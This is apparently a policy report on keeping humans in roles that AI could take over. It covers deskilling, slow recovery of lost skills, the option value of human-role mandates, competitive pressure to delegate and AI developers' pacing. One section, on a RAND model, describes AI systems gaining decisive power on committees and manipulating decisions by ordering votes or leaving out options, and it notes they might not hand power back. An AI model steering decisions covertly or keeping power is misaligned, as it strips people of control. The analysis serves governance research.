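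The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025) describes a longer study that supports the same conclusion. Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years after AI arrived and found no decline in their performance when they worked without it. Doctors who already had high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the AI system, and three more years of ordinary experience may have masked some loss of skill.

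Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how years of automated flying had affected the skills of 16 pilots. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. But they had become worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research from the 1970s found a similar pattern in pilots who took a break from flying, with mental skills fading within months. However, other researchers have found that heavy use of automation also weakens manual flying.

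The pilots' results are a problem for mandates that keep a person on hand to intervene. Overseers rarely need to steer, but they do need to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and decide what to do. Margondai and colleagues list these abilities as fading under automation, so a mandate that requires someone to be present but gives them nothing to do may preserve the wrong skills.

None of these studies timed a recovery from start to finish. The Norwegian trial suggests that a lasting loss of skill is unlikely for experts who have used AI for only months. Nobody has run a comparable test on experts who have gone ten years without doing the work.

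### How beginners become experts

A beginner who lets AI do the work has no earlier skill to recover. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill through disuse, from never-skilling, in which they never acquire it.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem, with high-school students who practised mathematics using GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reports that students with unrestricted access scored 17 percent lower on exams without AI than students who had practised on their own. A version of the tool that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The students had only four 90-minute sessions and were compared with other students, so the 17 percent measures learning that didn't happen. A school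 could probably make up a gap of that size with extra lessons.

Laboratory experiments give mixed results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and let a randomly chosen group get answers from an AI system. When both groups then worked alone on identical problems, those who had used AI did worse and gave up sooner. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign of harm when participants answered questions about their task without AI, and people with less education did slightly better if they had used it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, while those who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Participants chose whether to ask, so the weaker solvers may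 have asked more often.

People may also fail to notice what they haven't learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI advice helped players of a board game finish with 27 of 64 discs instead of 22. Once the advice stopped, they had no reliable advantage over players who had never received it, yet they rated their own success higher. A profession that relied on its members' own judgment could therefore overestimate how ready they are to work without AI.

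The effects of earlier tools give a reason not to assume that AI will erode human skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They think generative AI could differ because it takes over composing an answer as well as calculating, but they regard this as a hypothesis with only early and limited support.

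The more serious danger is that a profession stops training people for decades. Suppose careers last 30 years and a profession's members are spread evenly across all ages. If recruitment stops, a third of them will have retired after ten years and all of them after thirty. Rebuilding then depends on how many experts are left to teach. If each expert can train one newcomer every five years, the number of experts doubles every five years, ignoring retirements. A profession at half its former size would recover in five years, but one at a twentieth would need about 22 years.

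These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the timing of a decision to rebuild matters so much. They also suggest a more limited mandate, which would reserve a tenth of cases for trainees and their teachers and forgo only about a tenth of the benefit of delegation. If people later had to take back the whole role, they would need about 17 years on the same assumptions, but the profession would still have teachers.

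### What institutions know

An organisation can lose the ability to do a job even though many people elsewhere can still do it. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied an IT service firm whose managers dropped software that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as equipment. Once the software was gone, employees could no longer perform core accounting tasks, according to Aalto University's *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating*. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), the same researchers described how skills eroded as staff who relied on the automation became complacent, paid less attention to the process and grew less able to judge its output.

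The 2018 study also describes how the firm recovered. Colleges teach fixed-asset accounting and other firms practise it, so a company that has lost the skill can hire or retrain. The failure still came as a surprise, because nobody had noticed the loss while the software was running, and the managers chose to drop the software without knowing what the consequences would be.

Armed forces have more experience with this problem because soldiers must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real, a point made in MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention. The US Navy cut back its teaching of celestial navigation, the art of finding a ship's position from the sun and stars, once satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. It restored the training in the 2010s out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. The recovery was comparatively easy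 because the method was fully written down, the instruments were cheap, and merchant officers had never stopped learning it.

Britain found it much harder to regain its ability to design and build nuclear submarines. It ordered the Astute class in 1997, after a long gap in design work during which many experienced engineers and shipyard workers had left. The first boat entered service in 2010, years late and far over budget. Lost skill was only one cause, since the form of the contract and a new computer design system also created problems. But the knowledge needed to build a submarine is spread across thousands of people who have to work together, and much of it isn't in any manual. The builder needed help from engineers at the American submarine maker Electric Boat, so Britain's recovery depended partly on an ally that had kept building submarines.

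Both recoveries drew on people outside the organisation who had kept practising. If every firm and every country delegated the same work to AI at the same time, there would be no merchant officers or American engineers to ask. How hard it is to recover therefore depends on how widely others delegate. A single hospital or insurer has little reason to consider this when deciding whether to delegate.

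*AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations are wrong to expect their old abilities to return when they switch off an AI system, because staff have left, unwritten knowledge has been lost, and workflows still depend on the system. The argument is plausible, but its evidence on lost ability is thin. It relies on the accounting case and on Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, and Frimpong concedes that no independent account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring.

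### The legal standing to decide

Legislators can restore a human role in law faster than a medical school can train a doctor. The European Union moved the start dates of Article 14 with a single amending regulation, and it could bring them forward in the same way. Firms that had reorganised their work around AI would bear the main costs of restoring a human role, so they would have good reason to oppose the change.

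Legal authority to make a decision is of little use to people who lack the skill to make it. California's law would still let only licensed professionals deny care on medical grounds even if they had forgotten how to judge the cases. Skilled people can also lack the power to act, so a government that wants to keep its options open has to check for both skill and authority.

A Dutch scandal shows how people can use legal standing after an algorithm has done harm. Frimpong recounts how the tax authority used a self-learning system from 2013 to 2019 to flag possible childcare benefit fraud. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. Parliament could still investigate and hold ministers responsible, so the country could act on what it learned. But by 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had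 received compensation.

### The model of Park, Kim and Han

Most of this evidence suggests that recovery is possible but slow. Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, are more pessimistic. In their mathematical model, human capability collapses abruptly once AI becomes good enough, and people are then very unlikely to regain it. The model tracks human capability, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

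dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

The first equation gives the change in capability over time. People learn at a rate α, but only from the work they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know very little and when they are close to mastery. The small number ε, normally 0.01, lets someone with no capability start learning. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with delegation.

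The second equation gives the change in delegation. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and γ measures how strongly they respond to that gap. They also face social pressure, of strength δ, to match D̄, the average level of delegation in the population.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: people either keep their full capability and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and lose all capability. The outcome depends on where they start, because both processes are self-reinforcing. For example, people who practice less lose skill, which gives them a reason to delegate more.

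Park and colleagues then simulate 100 people who vary randomly in how they learn and delegate. Average capability stays above 0.80 when K is below 0.80, but falls to 0.594 when K is 0.85 and to 0.162 when K is 0.90. Capability falls fastest near 0.85, so they place the threshold there. To estimate K for real systems, they divide AI scores on four tests, including medical and bar exams, by the scores of human experts. On this measure, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023. Exam scores are a poor guide to whether a system can do a whole job, and the paper treats these values as upper bounds.

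The most important claim for option value is that the dependent state is nearly irreversible. The paper predicts that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Its first equation doesn't support this. With the paper's standard values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, people who start with no capability and stop delegating completely regain half of full capability in about 92 time units. The paper gives 77.8 units in one place and about 2,000 in another. Ninety-two units is less than two years if a unit is a week, and less than eight years if it is a month.

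Relearning in the model can be faster than forgetting. With the standard forgetting rate of 0.03, people who delegate everything take about 146 time units to fall from a capability of 0.8 to 0.01. If they then stop delegating, they return to 0.8 in about 105.

People stay dependent in the model because of the second equation. Someone with little skill and access to a highly capable AI system will keep delegating, and so will everyone around them. They could relearn the work, but only if something kept them away from the AI for long enough. The model is therefore better evidence for a problem of collective choice than for a permanent loss of ability.

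The slow start to relearning is also an assumption. With ε set to zero, learning depends entirely on what people already know, so a population that has lost all capability can never regain any. Yet every generation is born without these skills and learns them from teachers, books and practice. Park and colleagues partly accept this. They find that recovery takes only 28 units if ε is 0.25, and they recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships to keep ε high. A more realistic model would let ε fall as teachers retire, which would make recovery easy at first and hard only after a generation or so.

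The calibration is also weak. Park and colleagues estimate the forgetting rate separately for education, endoscopy, navigation and aviation, each time fitting one unknown number to one observed decline, so any decline would fit perfectly. For aviation, they treat the 38 percent of pilots who failed certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill spread over 20 years. For endoscopy, they convert the Polish result into a loss of 2 percent a week. At that rate, forgetting alone would leave doctors with less than 5 percent of their original ability after three years, but Okumura and colleagues found no decline over the same period. Practice on days without AI could explain some of the difference, but the calibration formula leaves practice out.

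A larger test uses mathematics scores from 15 countries in PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The model fits 102 scores closely with only three adjustable numbers. However, this test uses only the first equation and substitutes each country's internet use for delegation, so it provides no evidence about the threshold in K. Each round of PISA also tests a new group of teenagers, so a falling score can't show that anyone forgot anything. The paper states that the threshold is a hypothesis derived from the model and that nobody has observed it.

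Mandatory practice also achieves less than the paper's summary suggests. With K at 0.9 and no such rule, average capability ends at 0.159. If people must do 20 percent of their tasks without AI, it ends at 0.305, which is the 92 percent improvement that Park and colleagues report. But the simulated people start at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60 percent of their capability. The paper sets the threshold for a resilient society at 0.5, and only a 40 percent rule exceeds it, at 0.528. That rule amounts to two working days in five without AI and gives up roughly two-fifths of AI's benefit, twice as much as the 20 percent rule.

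The idea of scheduled practice doesn't depend on this model. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and track doctors' performance with and without it separately. These records would show how much practice a given skill needs, which no simulation can show. They would also reveal a gradual loss of skill that could otherwise go unnoticed for years if no disaster exposed it.

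### What slow recovery does to the cost ceiling

No study or case here shows people unable to relearn a skill while teachers and records remained. An individual expert who loses a skill seems able to regain it, probably within months if the loss is recent. A broken training route or a scattered workforce can take years or decades to rebuild, at great expense. Some losses could be permanent. Unwritten knowledge disappears when the last person who has it dies, although later generations may rediscover it. People could also lose the power to decide that they want a role back, in which case the other three kinds of capacity would not help them.

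A defender of mandates doesn't need to prove that a loss is permanent, because harm also builds up during a slow recovery. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that delegation turns out to do harm worth 5 a year until people take the role back. With full learning, the ceiling is still the probability of harm times the loss, but the loss now depends on how long recovery takes. The table discounts future harm at 3 percent a year.

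| Time to take the role back | Present value of the harm | Cost ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 43 | 8.5 |
| 20 years | 74 | 15 |
| Never | 167 | 33 |

Preventing a loss that takes 20 years to repair justifies giving up almost half as much benefit as preventing a permanent one. If the retraining and reorganising needed to rebuild the lost capacity would cost another 20 units, the most benefit worth giving up rises by up to 4 units.

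Anything that shortens recovery lowers the maximum value of a full mandate. If a small teaching core, good records and regular practice could cut recovery time from 20 years to 2, that maximum would fall from 15 to about 2. A defender of the full mandate would then have to show that these cheaper measures wouldn't work for the role in question. They are least likely to work where the knowledge is spread across many people and mostly unwritten, as in submarine building, or where everyone delegates at once and no outsiders retain the skill.

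## When is retained control an option that people can use?

Even a country with many trained physicians gets no option value from a mandate for human control if the physicians can't act on what they know, and many mandates don't ensure that they can. Suppose a law requires a physician to sign every refusal of care that an insurer's AI system proposes. If the system produces 400 refusals a day, one physician working an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, the physician can check only 24 and has to sign the other 376 almost unread.

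### What turns a right to refuse into an option

Business strategists met this problem earlier, when it became fashionable to call any small first investment in an uncertain project a real option. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, objected that flexibility comes from being able to stop, not from paying in stages, so a company that can't bring itself to abandon a project doesn't hold a real option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), which models when firms should adopt AI, condenses their test to a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful later choice. A firm that pays for a limited trial of an AI system meets all three conditions, because it may walk away, can lose no more than the price of the trial, and will know more before it decides on full deployment.

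The physician formally has the right to refuse, but the credibility of that right depends on what happens to physicians who refuse often. Adner and Levinthal contrast executives, who hold many options and can drop one with little loss, with the managers of a single project, whose careers may suffer if it closes. Similarly, an insurer's board could abandon its AI system with little loss, but the manager who introduced it has strong reasons to keep it running, and so does a physician whose targets assume 400 files a day.

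The possible loss isn't limited either. In the two-period example, the only loss from waiting is the forgone benefit, because people are still making the decisions. When the physician has no time to withhold a signature, the AI system is already making the decisions, and any harm from them has already begun. The insurer pays the physician's salary, but patients still bear the risk that the physician was hired to remove.

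A later choice is meaningful only if someone eventually compares the evidence with a standard and decides. Adner and Levinthal explain why companies often fail to do this. A trial can show that a project works but not that it never will, because more money, a new version or a different market might still rescue it. Managers at one technology firm told them of a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally marked for closure but kept sparing. An AI system that wrongly refuses too many patients could easily be kept in use the same way, because its supplier can always promise that the next version will be better.

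Their remedy is to set the milestones, the deadline and the person who decides before the project starts. For instance, a regulator could announce that physicians will take the work back if an audit on a given date finds more than 2 percent of refusals wrongful, and could assign the decision to an official whose budget doesn't depend on the system. Adner and Levinthal admit that a firm that keeps to its criteria will sometimes abandon a project just before it would have succeeded. Their point about proof also applies to mandates, because no trial can show that delegation will never do harm. A mandate without criteria for lifting it can therefore outlive its purpose for the same reason that failing projects do.

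Outsiders can check whether anyone uses the right. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is ambiguous by itself. If the system is wrong in 2 percent of cases and the physician overrides 0.1 percent, the physician is catching at most one error in twenty. If the system is wrong in only 0.1 percent, the same rate could reflect perfect review. An auditor could distinguish these cases by adding files with known errors to the queue and counting how many the physician catches.

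### The RAND model of who can decide

A signature rule covers one decision at a time, but defenders of mandates also worry about who can settle the decisions of a whole organisation or state. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) addresses that worry with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. The model's basic unit is the decisive coalition, a set of members who get their way whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it stops being decisive when any one member leaves. Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

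A committee of five that decides by majority illustrates the metrics. Any three members can carry a vote, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table shows what happens as the membership changes, assuming that copies of one AI system always vote alike.

| Voting members | Minimal decisive coalitions | Votes in each | Coalitions of people only |
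|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Three people, with two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Three people and two unrelated AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Three people and two copies of one AI system | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Two people and three copies of one AI system | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways AI erodes human agency. Consider a committee of five people. Abolishing two seats because software now does the work is human disenfranchisement, since fewer people take part in decisions. Giving those two seats to AI systems is AI enfranchisement. The third problem arises when the two systems are copies that vote together. They then need only one person's vote for a majority, while the three people can outvote them only if they all agree.

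With one more copy, the committee reaches what Moon and Boudreaux call the terminal state, where a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. The two remaining people still vote, but their votes never affect the outcome. The size of a winning coalition is three at both the start and the end, so an observer who tracked only size would miss the change.

In the third route, AI agenda control, people still cast every vote. Suppose five people must choose between suppliers A, B and C. Two of them rank the suppliers A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B by three votes to two, B beats C by four to one, and C beats A by three to two. If they vote on two suppliers first and then vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins. An AI system that sets the order can pick the result without casting a vote. It would have even more power if it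 also drew up the list of suppliers. Boudreaux regards this route as the subtlest because people may never learn which options the system left out.

The metrics have to be read together. A human committee that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, the whole committee, even though its members have not lost control to AI. The metrics also measure only formal power. Under California's law, a licensed professional alone decides whether to refuse care, and the score is the same whether that person studies the file or signs it unread. Anyone who uses the model to judge a mandate therefore also needs records of overrides and of how long decisions took.

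It is also unclear how final the terminal state is. Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take it, and removing AI from so many decision-making structures would be costly and complex. Time and money could overcome the second and third obstacles, as with other lost human capacity. The first could be permanent, but only if nobody outside the committee can change its rules. A company whose board is in the terminal state may still have shareholders who can dismiss the AI members. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, ways to replace the systems, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

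Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires expertise, institutional knowledge and working procedures for deliberation. For example, an insurer could give physicians a random tenth of one month's files without the AI system's recommendations, then measure how many they decide, how accurately, and whether their decisions take effect. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for fields such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Those minimums would amount to human-role mandates, and the test would show whether they were working.

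### The chance that control lasts

Regular tests would also help to estimate the probability that a mandate preserves real control until the second period, which the two-period example has so far assumed to be 1. Here q stands for that probability, no longer for the probability of learning the truth. Waiting is worth 8 if control lasts, and −4 if delegation goes ahead in the second period regardless of the evidence.

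value of waiting = 8q − 4(1 − q) = 12q − 4

Delegating now is still worth B − 4, where B is the immediate benefit, so the largest benefit worth forgoing to retain control falls from 12 to 12q. If the forgone benefit is 10, retaining control is worthwhile only if q exceeds five sixths, or about 83 percent. Even a mandate with an 80 percent chance of lasting falls slightly short, because it justifies forgoing a benefit of at most 9.6.

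This probability multiplies the terms of the earlier formula:

cost ceiling = probability of harm × size of the loss × chance that people can't reverse it × q

If q is 0.8 and there is an even chance of reversing the delegation, the ceiling is 0.2 × 60 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4.8. A defender who concedes a little doubt at each step can lower the ceiling to well under half the original figure.

The formula also gives the value of strengthening a mandate. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 1.2 to the value of waiting, so a government that is keeping the mandate anyway should be willing to spend up to that much on extra reviewers, audits or legal protection for people who refuse. For the physician with 72 seconds per file, q may be close to zero, in which case option value can justify giving up almost no benefit to keep the mandate. Critics who accept the theory can still fairly object to paying for such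 a mandate.

### Rivals who delegate first

Overwork and bad incentives inside an organisation lower q, and so does competition from outside it. Adner and Levinthal note that a real option rarely has a fixed expiry date but can effectively expire when a rival acts, at a time nobody can predict. Tewari leaves strategic competition out of the model to isolate the question of timing, so the advice to run trials early and commit late assumes that the choice will still be available.

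Economists study how rivals affect the value of waiting through real-option games, in which several players hold competing options. Steven Grenadier found that this value shrinks towards zero as the number of competing firms grows, so firms invest almost as soon as a project breaks even. Nalin Kulatilaka and Enrico Perotti showed that uncertainty, which normally favours waiting, can favour investing early if an early move discourages rivals from entering. Adner and Levinthal warn that such results depend heavily on parameter values that nobody can measure accurately for many important strategic choices.

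To illustrate the mechanism, suppose two firms each face the gains and losses in the two-period example, with B at 10. Suppose also that if either firm delegates in the first period, the other has to delegate in the second. The table gives one firm's expected value.

| This firm's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 8 | −4 |
| Delegate now | 6 | 6 |

A firm that waits while its rival delegates faces the same expected loss as its rival and also gives up the 10. Waiting is better only if the firm is more than five-sixths sure that its rival will wait too. This is equivalent to the condition on q.

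The fear of being left behind is enough to make both firms delegate here, although each would rather wait if the other did. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It becomes a prisoner's dilemma if delegating alone also wins customers from the rival and is worth 9 instead of 6. Each firm then does better by delegating no matter what the other does, and both end up with 6 when they could have had 8. Good reason to trust each other is all the firms need in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma they also need a penalty for delegating first.

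More rivals make waiting harder to sustain. Suppose a firm's control survives only if every rival holds back, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of doing so. With three rivals, the probability q that control survives is about 0.86 and waiting is still worthwhile, but with four it falls to about 0.81 and the firm should delegate now. Real rivals watch one another, so their choices won't be independent, and one defection could set off several.

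However, Adner and Levinthal point out that a rival's entry into one market may leave an option open in others. A hospital in one country can keep its human reviewers when hospitals abroad drop theirs, because few patients will travel for a cheaper review. Software companies and armed forces are much less able to wait.

### One company's delay

AI developers provide a recent example of restraint under competition. Choosing whether to build more capable systems differs from a human-role mandate, but it involves the same trade-off between benefits now and the ability to decide later. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, before developers refine a model's behaviour. The delay, which no incident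 prompted, is to last at least six weeks, until January. According to the announcement, as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), its main purpose is to better secure the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend).

Amodei called Anthropic's six-week pause very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The effect on the race as a whole looks much smaller, since Anthropic and its rivals are still doing research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

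The company will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects that doing this throughout the period when AI accelerates its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed that legislators require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the AI Futures Project's model to this proposal and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had earlier hoped that pacing could provide an extra year or two.

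All these figures come from one family of models with very uncertain inputs, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also measure only delay. Anthropic's six-week delay may still make its own model safer and harder to steal, whatever its rivals do. It does much less to preserve society's chance to decide later, because that chance depends on every developer.

### What coordination can restore

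Defenders of retained control reply that this is an argument for binding the rivals too. If the rivals are all domestic, an ordinary law can bind them, and q then depends mainly on whether the law is enforced and whether the legislature keeps it. The case for a mandate is therefore much stronger for licensed local services than for work that crosses borders.

People who build AI have asked for this kind of coordination. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and the company's co-founder Jack Clark compared the present situation to driving a car without a brake pedal. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case they are needed. They asked for help because no company can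 create a usable option alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could already require American companies to slow down and would need little time to set up the rules.

Foreign rivals are harder to bind. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Trump administration's reply, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei also considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first. Lifland instead concludes from the short American lead that an international agreement is probably necessary if making superintelligent AI safe takes many years of slower progress, far longer than that lead.

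Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that voluntary pauses by industry can't change the race between states, and propose deterrence instead. Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or even by striking its data centres. In the two-firm example, this threat would be a penalty for moving first. Deterrence doesn't require rivals to trust each other, but it could cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that keeping it stable would require clear escalation rules and data centres far from cities.

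Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while leaving current safe uses of AI alone. Because the parties don't trust each other, much of the plan is about verification.

Verification and penalties can partly replace each other. In the harsher version of the example, where delegating alone is worth 9, no amount of trust makes waiting worthwhile without a penalty. With a penalty of 2 for delegating in the first period, waiting is worthwhile if each side is at least about 89 percent sure that the other is waiting too. With a penalty of 4, 67 percent is enough.

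## Could the same reasoning favour delegating sooner?

So far, this report has treated keeping people in a role as leaving society's options open and delegation as closing them. Critics use the same theory to argue for delegating sooner. They say that laws are also hard to undo, and that some harms of AI may come to light only when people use it. Waiting can also lead to deaths, which no later decision can reverse.

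### Laws that outlast their reasons

Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option of their own. They can act now or wait until they know more, and passing a rule early gives up some of that flexibility. He argues that AI would still be governed in the meantime. He counts more than 500 US federal regulations, standards and other documents that already bear on AI, alongside powers to protect consumers and recall products.

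Rules on a fast-moving technology can go out of date. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give the example of SB 1047, a vetoed Californian bill from 2024 that would have covered only AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Changing the bill's $100 million threshold would have taken a new bill. Federal rules would also be slow to correct, since Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

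The two-period example shows how much this matters. Let s be the chance that legislators fail to lift a mandate after good news, and u the chance that people can't reverse delegation after bad news. With an expected later gain of 8 and an expected loss of 12,

cost ceiling = 12u − 8s

If both the mandate and the delegation are permanent, the ceiling is 4, as before. If the mandate is permanent but people have an even chance of reversing the delegation, the formula gives −2. In that case, the mandate would not be worth keeping even if it gave up no immediate benefit, and Rinehart would be right. If the delegation is permanent but legislators have an even chance of lifting the mandate, the ceiling is 8.

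Whether delegation or a statute is harder to reverse probably depends on how much time has passed. Soon after an insurer hands its reviews to AI, the former reviewers are still available, and the insurer could rehire them faster than a legislature could repeal a statute. Twenty years later, most of them have retired, and repealing the statute would be quicker.

Rinehart also overlooks what happens while legislators wait. The firm in Pindyck's factory example keeps its money while it waits. A legislature keeps its authority, but firms continue to delegate work to AI, so fewer people are left who could take that work back if the legislature required it. Existing legal powers can be used to take a faulty AI system off the market, but they don't train people to replace it.

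An expiry date is one possible compromise, but inertia can still do harm because the mandate lapses unless legislators renew it. Suppose legislators fail to act a quarter of the time. A permanent mandate is then worth 6 instead of 8, because they sometimes fail to lift it after good news. An expiring mandate is worth only 5, because they sometimes fail to renew it after bad news, which does more harm. If the possible loss were 30 instead of 60, the expiring mandate would be worth 6.5 and would be the better choice.

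The value of waiting also counts against laws that stop others from legislating. A budget bill before Congress in June 2025 would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock object that Congress would have been unlikely to reverse the ban and had nothing to replace the state laws with. The ban would also have slowed learning, because researchers can compare states with a mandate like California's to states without one.

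### Harms that only use can reveal

Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model favours gradual adoption, assume that people learn about AI's harms as time passes, however little they use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much depends on that assumption by considering the case where people learn about them only by using AI.

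In Gans's model, a planner decides in each of two periods what share of an activity to hand to AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, but a harmful technology also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share adopted, so a planner who adopts none of it in that period learns nothing about whether it is harmful.

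Suppose b is 10 and d is 30, and ignore discounting. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt only if the probability of harm were below a third. If adoption is reversible and the planner learns from it, full adoption is worthwhile up to a probability of one half. At 40 percent, for example, the first period brings an expected loss of 2. But the planner then knows the truth and has a 60 percent chance of gaining 10 in the second period, so adopting is worth 4 overall. In general, full adoption pays when

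probability of harm < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in the same proof imply a plus.)

Irreversible adoption calls for more care. With these numbers, the planner should adopt fully only if the probability of harm is at most 20 percent, and partially if it is between 20 and about 38 percent. At 30 percent, a planner who would have adopted everything if learning were impossible adopts 58 percent, to limit the damage if the news is bad. At 36 percent, a planner who would have adopted nothing adopts 44 percent, to find out. (Gans's formula puts the upper limit at 43 percent, but above 38 percent the planner would do better never to adopt.)

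Gans compares this with what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover harm without any adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning changes adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt without learning anything more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
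| By doing | Faster | Slower for an optimist, and possibly faster for a pessimist |
| In the lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Lab tests work well for drugs and building materials, which behave similarly outside the lab. Gans thinks they work less well when a technology changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change its users' habits after release. Generative AI might demotivate students at first but give them better ways to learn in the long run, so a test could also delay something useful.

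Defenders of mandates can accept all this and still doubt that using AI will reveal the harm they fear. In Gans's model, full adoption reveals the truth by the end of the first period. An insurer that stops using physician reviewers would soon learn how often its AI system wrongly refuses care, provided someone audits the refusals. But it might not learn for a decade or more that nobody can still do the reviewers' job, because the loss has no effect until someone needs a reviewer.

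Using the technology teaches people about it but also gradually weakens their ability to go back to working without it. Adoption that is reversible at first can become irreversible by the time people discover its harms. Whether Gans's argument favours speed therefore depends partly on how much human capacity society keeps. Anyone who wants rapid adoption has good reason to pay for the teachers, records and practice that keep it reversible. Gans similarly recommends investing in the ability to limit harm in general once it appears.

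### Trials and speed limits

A small trial can provide much of what both sides want. Suppose the government lets AI take over a tenth of the tasks in the first period. Nobody can reverse this, but the trial brings an immediate benefit of 1 and reveals whether delegation is safe. The government then delegates the rest only if that is safe, so the expected later gain is 8. If delegation is harmful, the tenth already delegated causes a tenth of the damage, an expected loss of 1.2.

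value of the trial = 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8

Delegating everything at once is worth 6, and a ban that yields no information is worth 0. Waiting is worth 8 if the truth is certain to emerge with time, which is still slightly better than the trial. If there is more than a 2.5 percent chance that it won't emerge, the trial is better.

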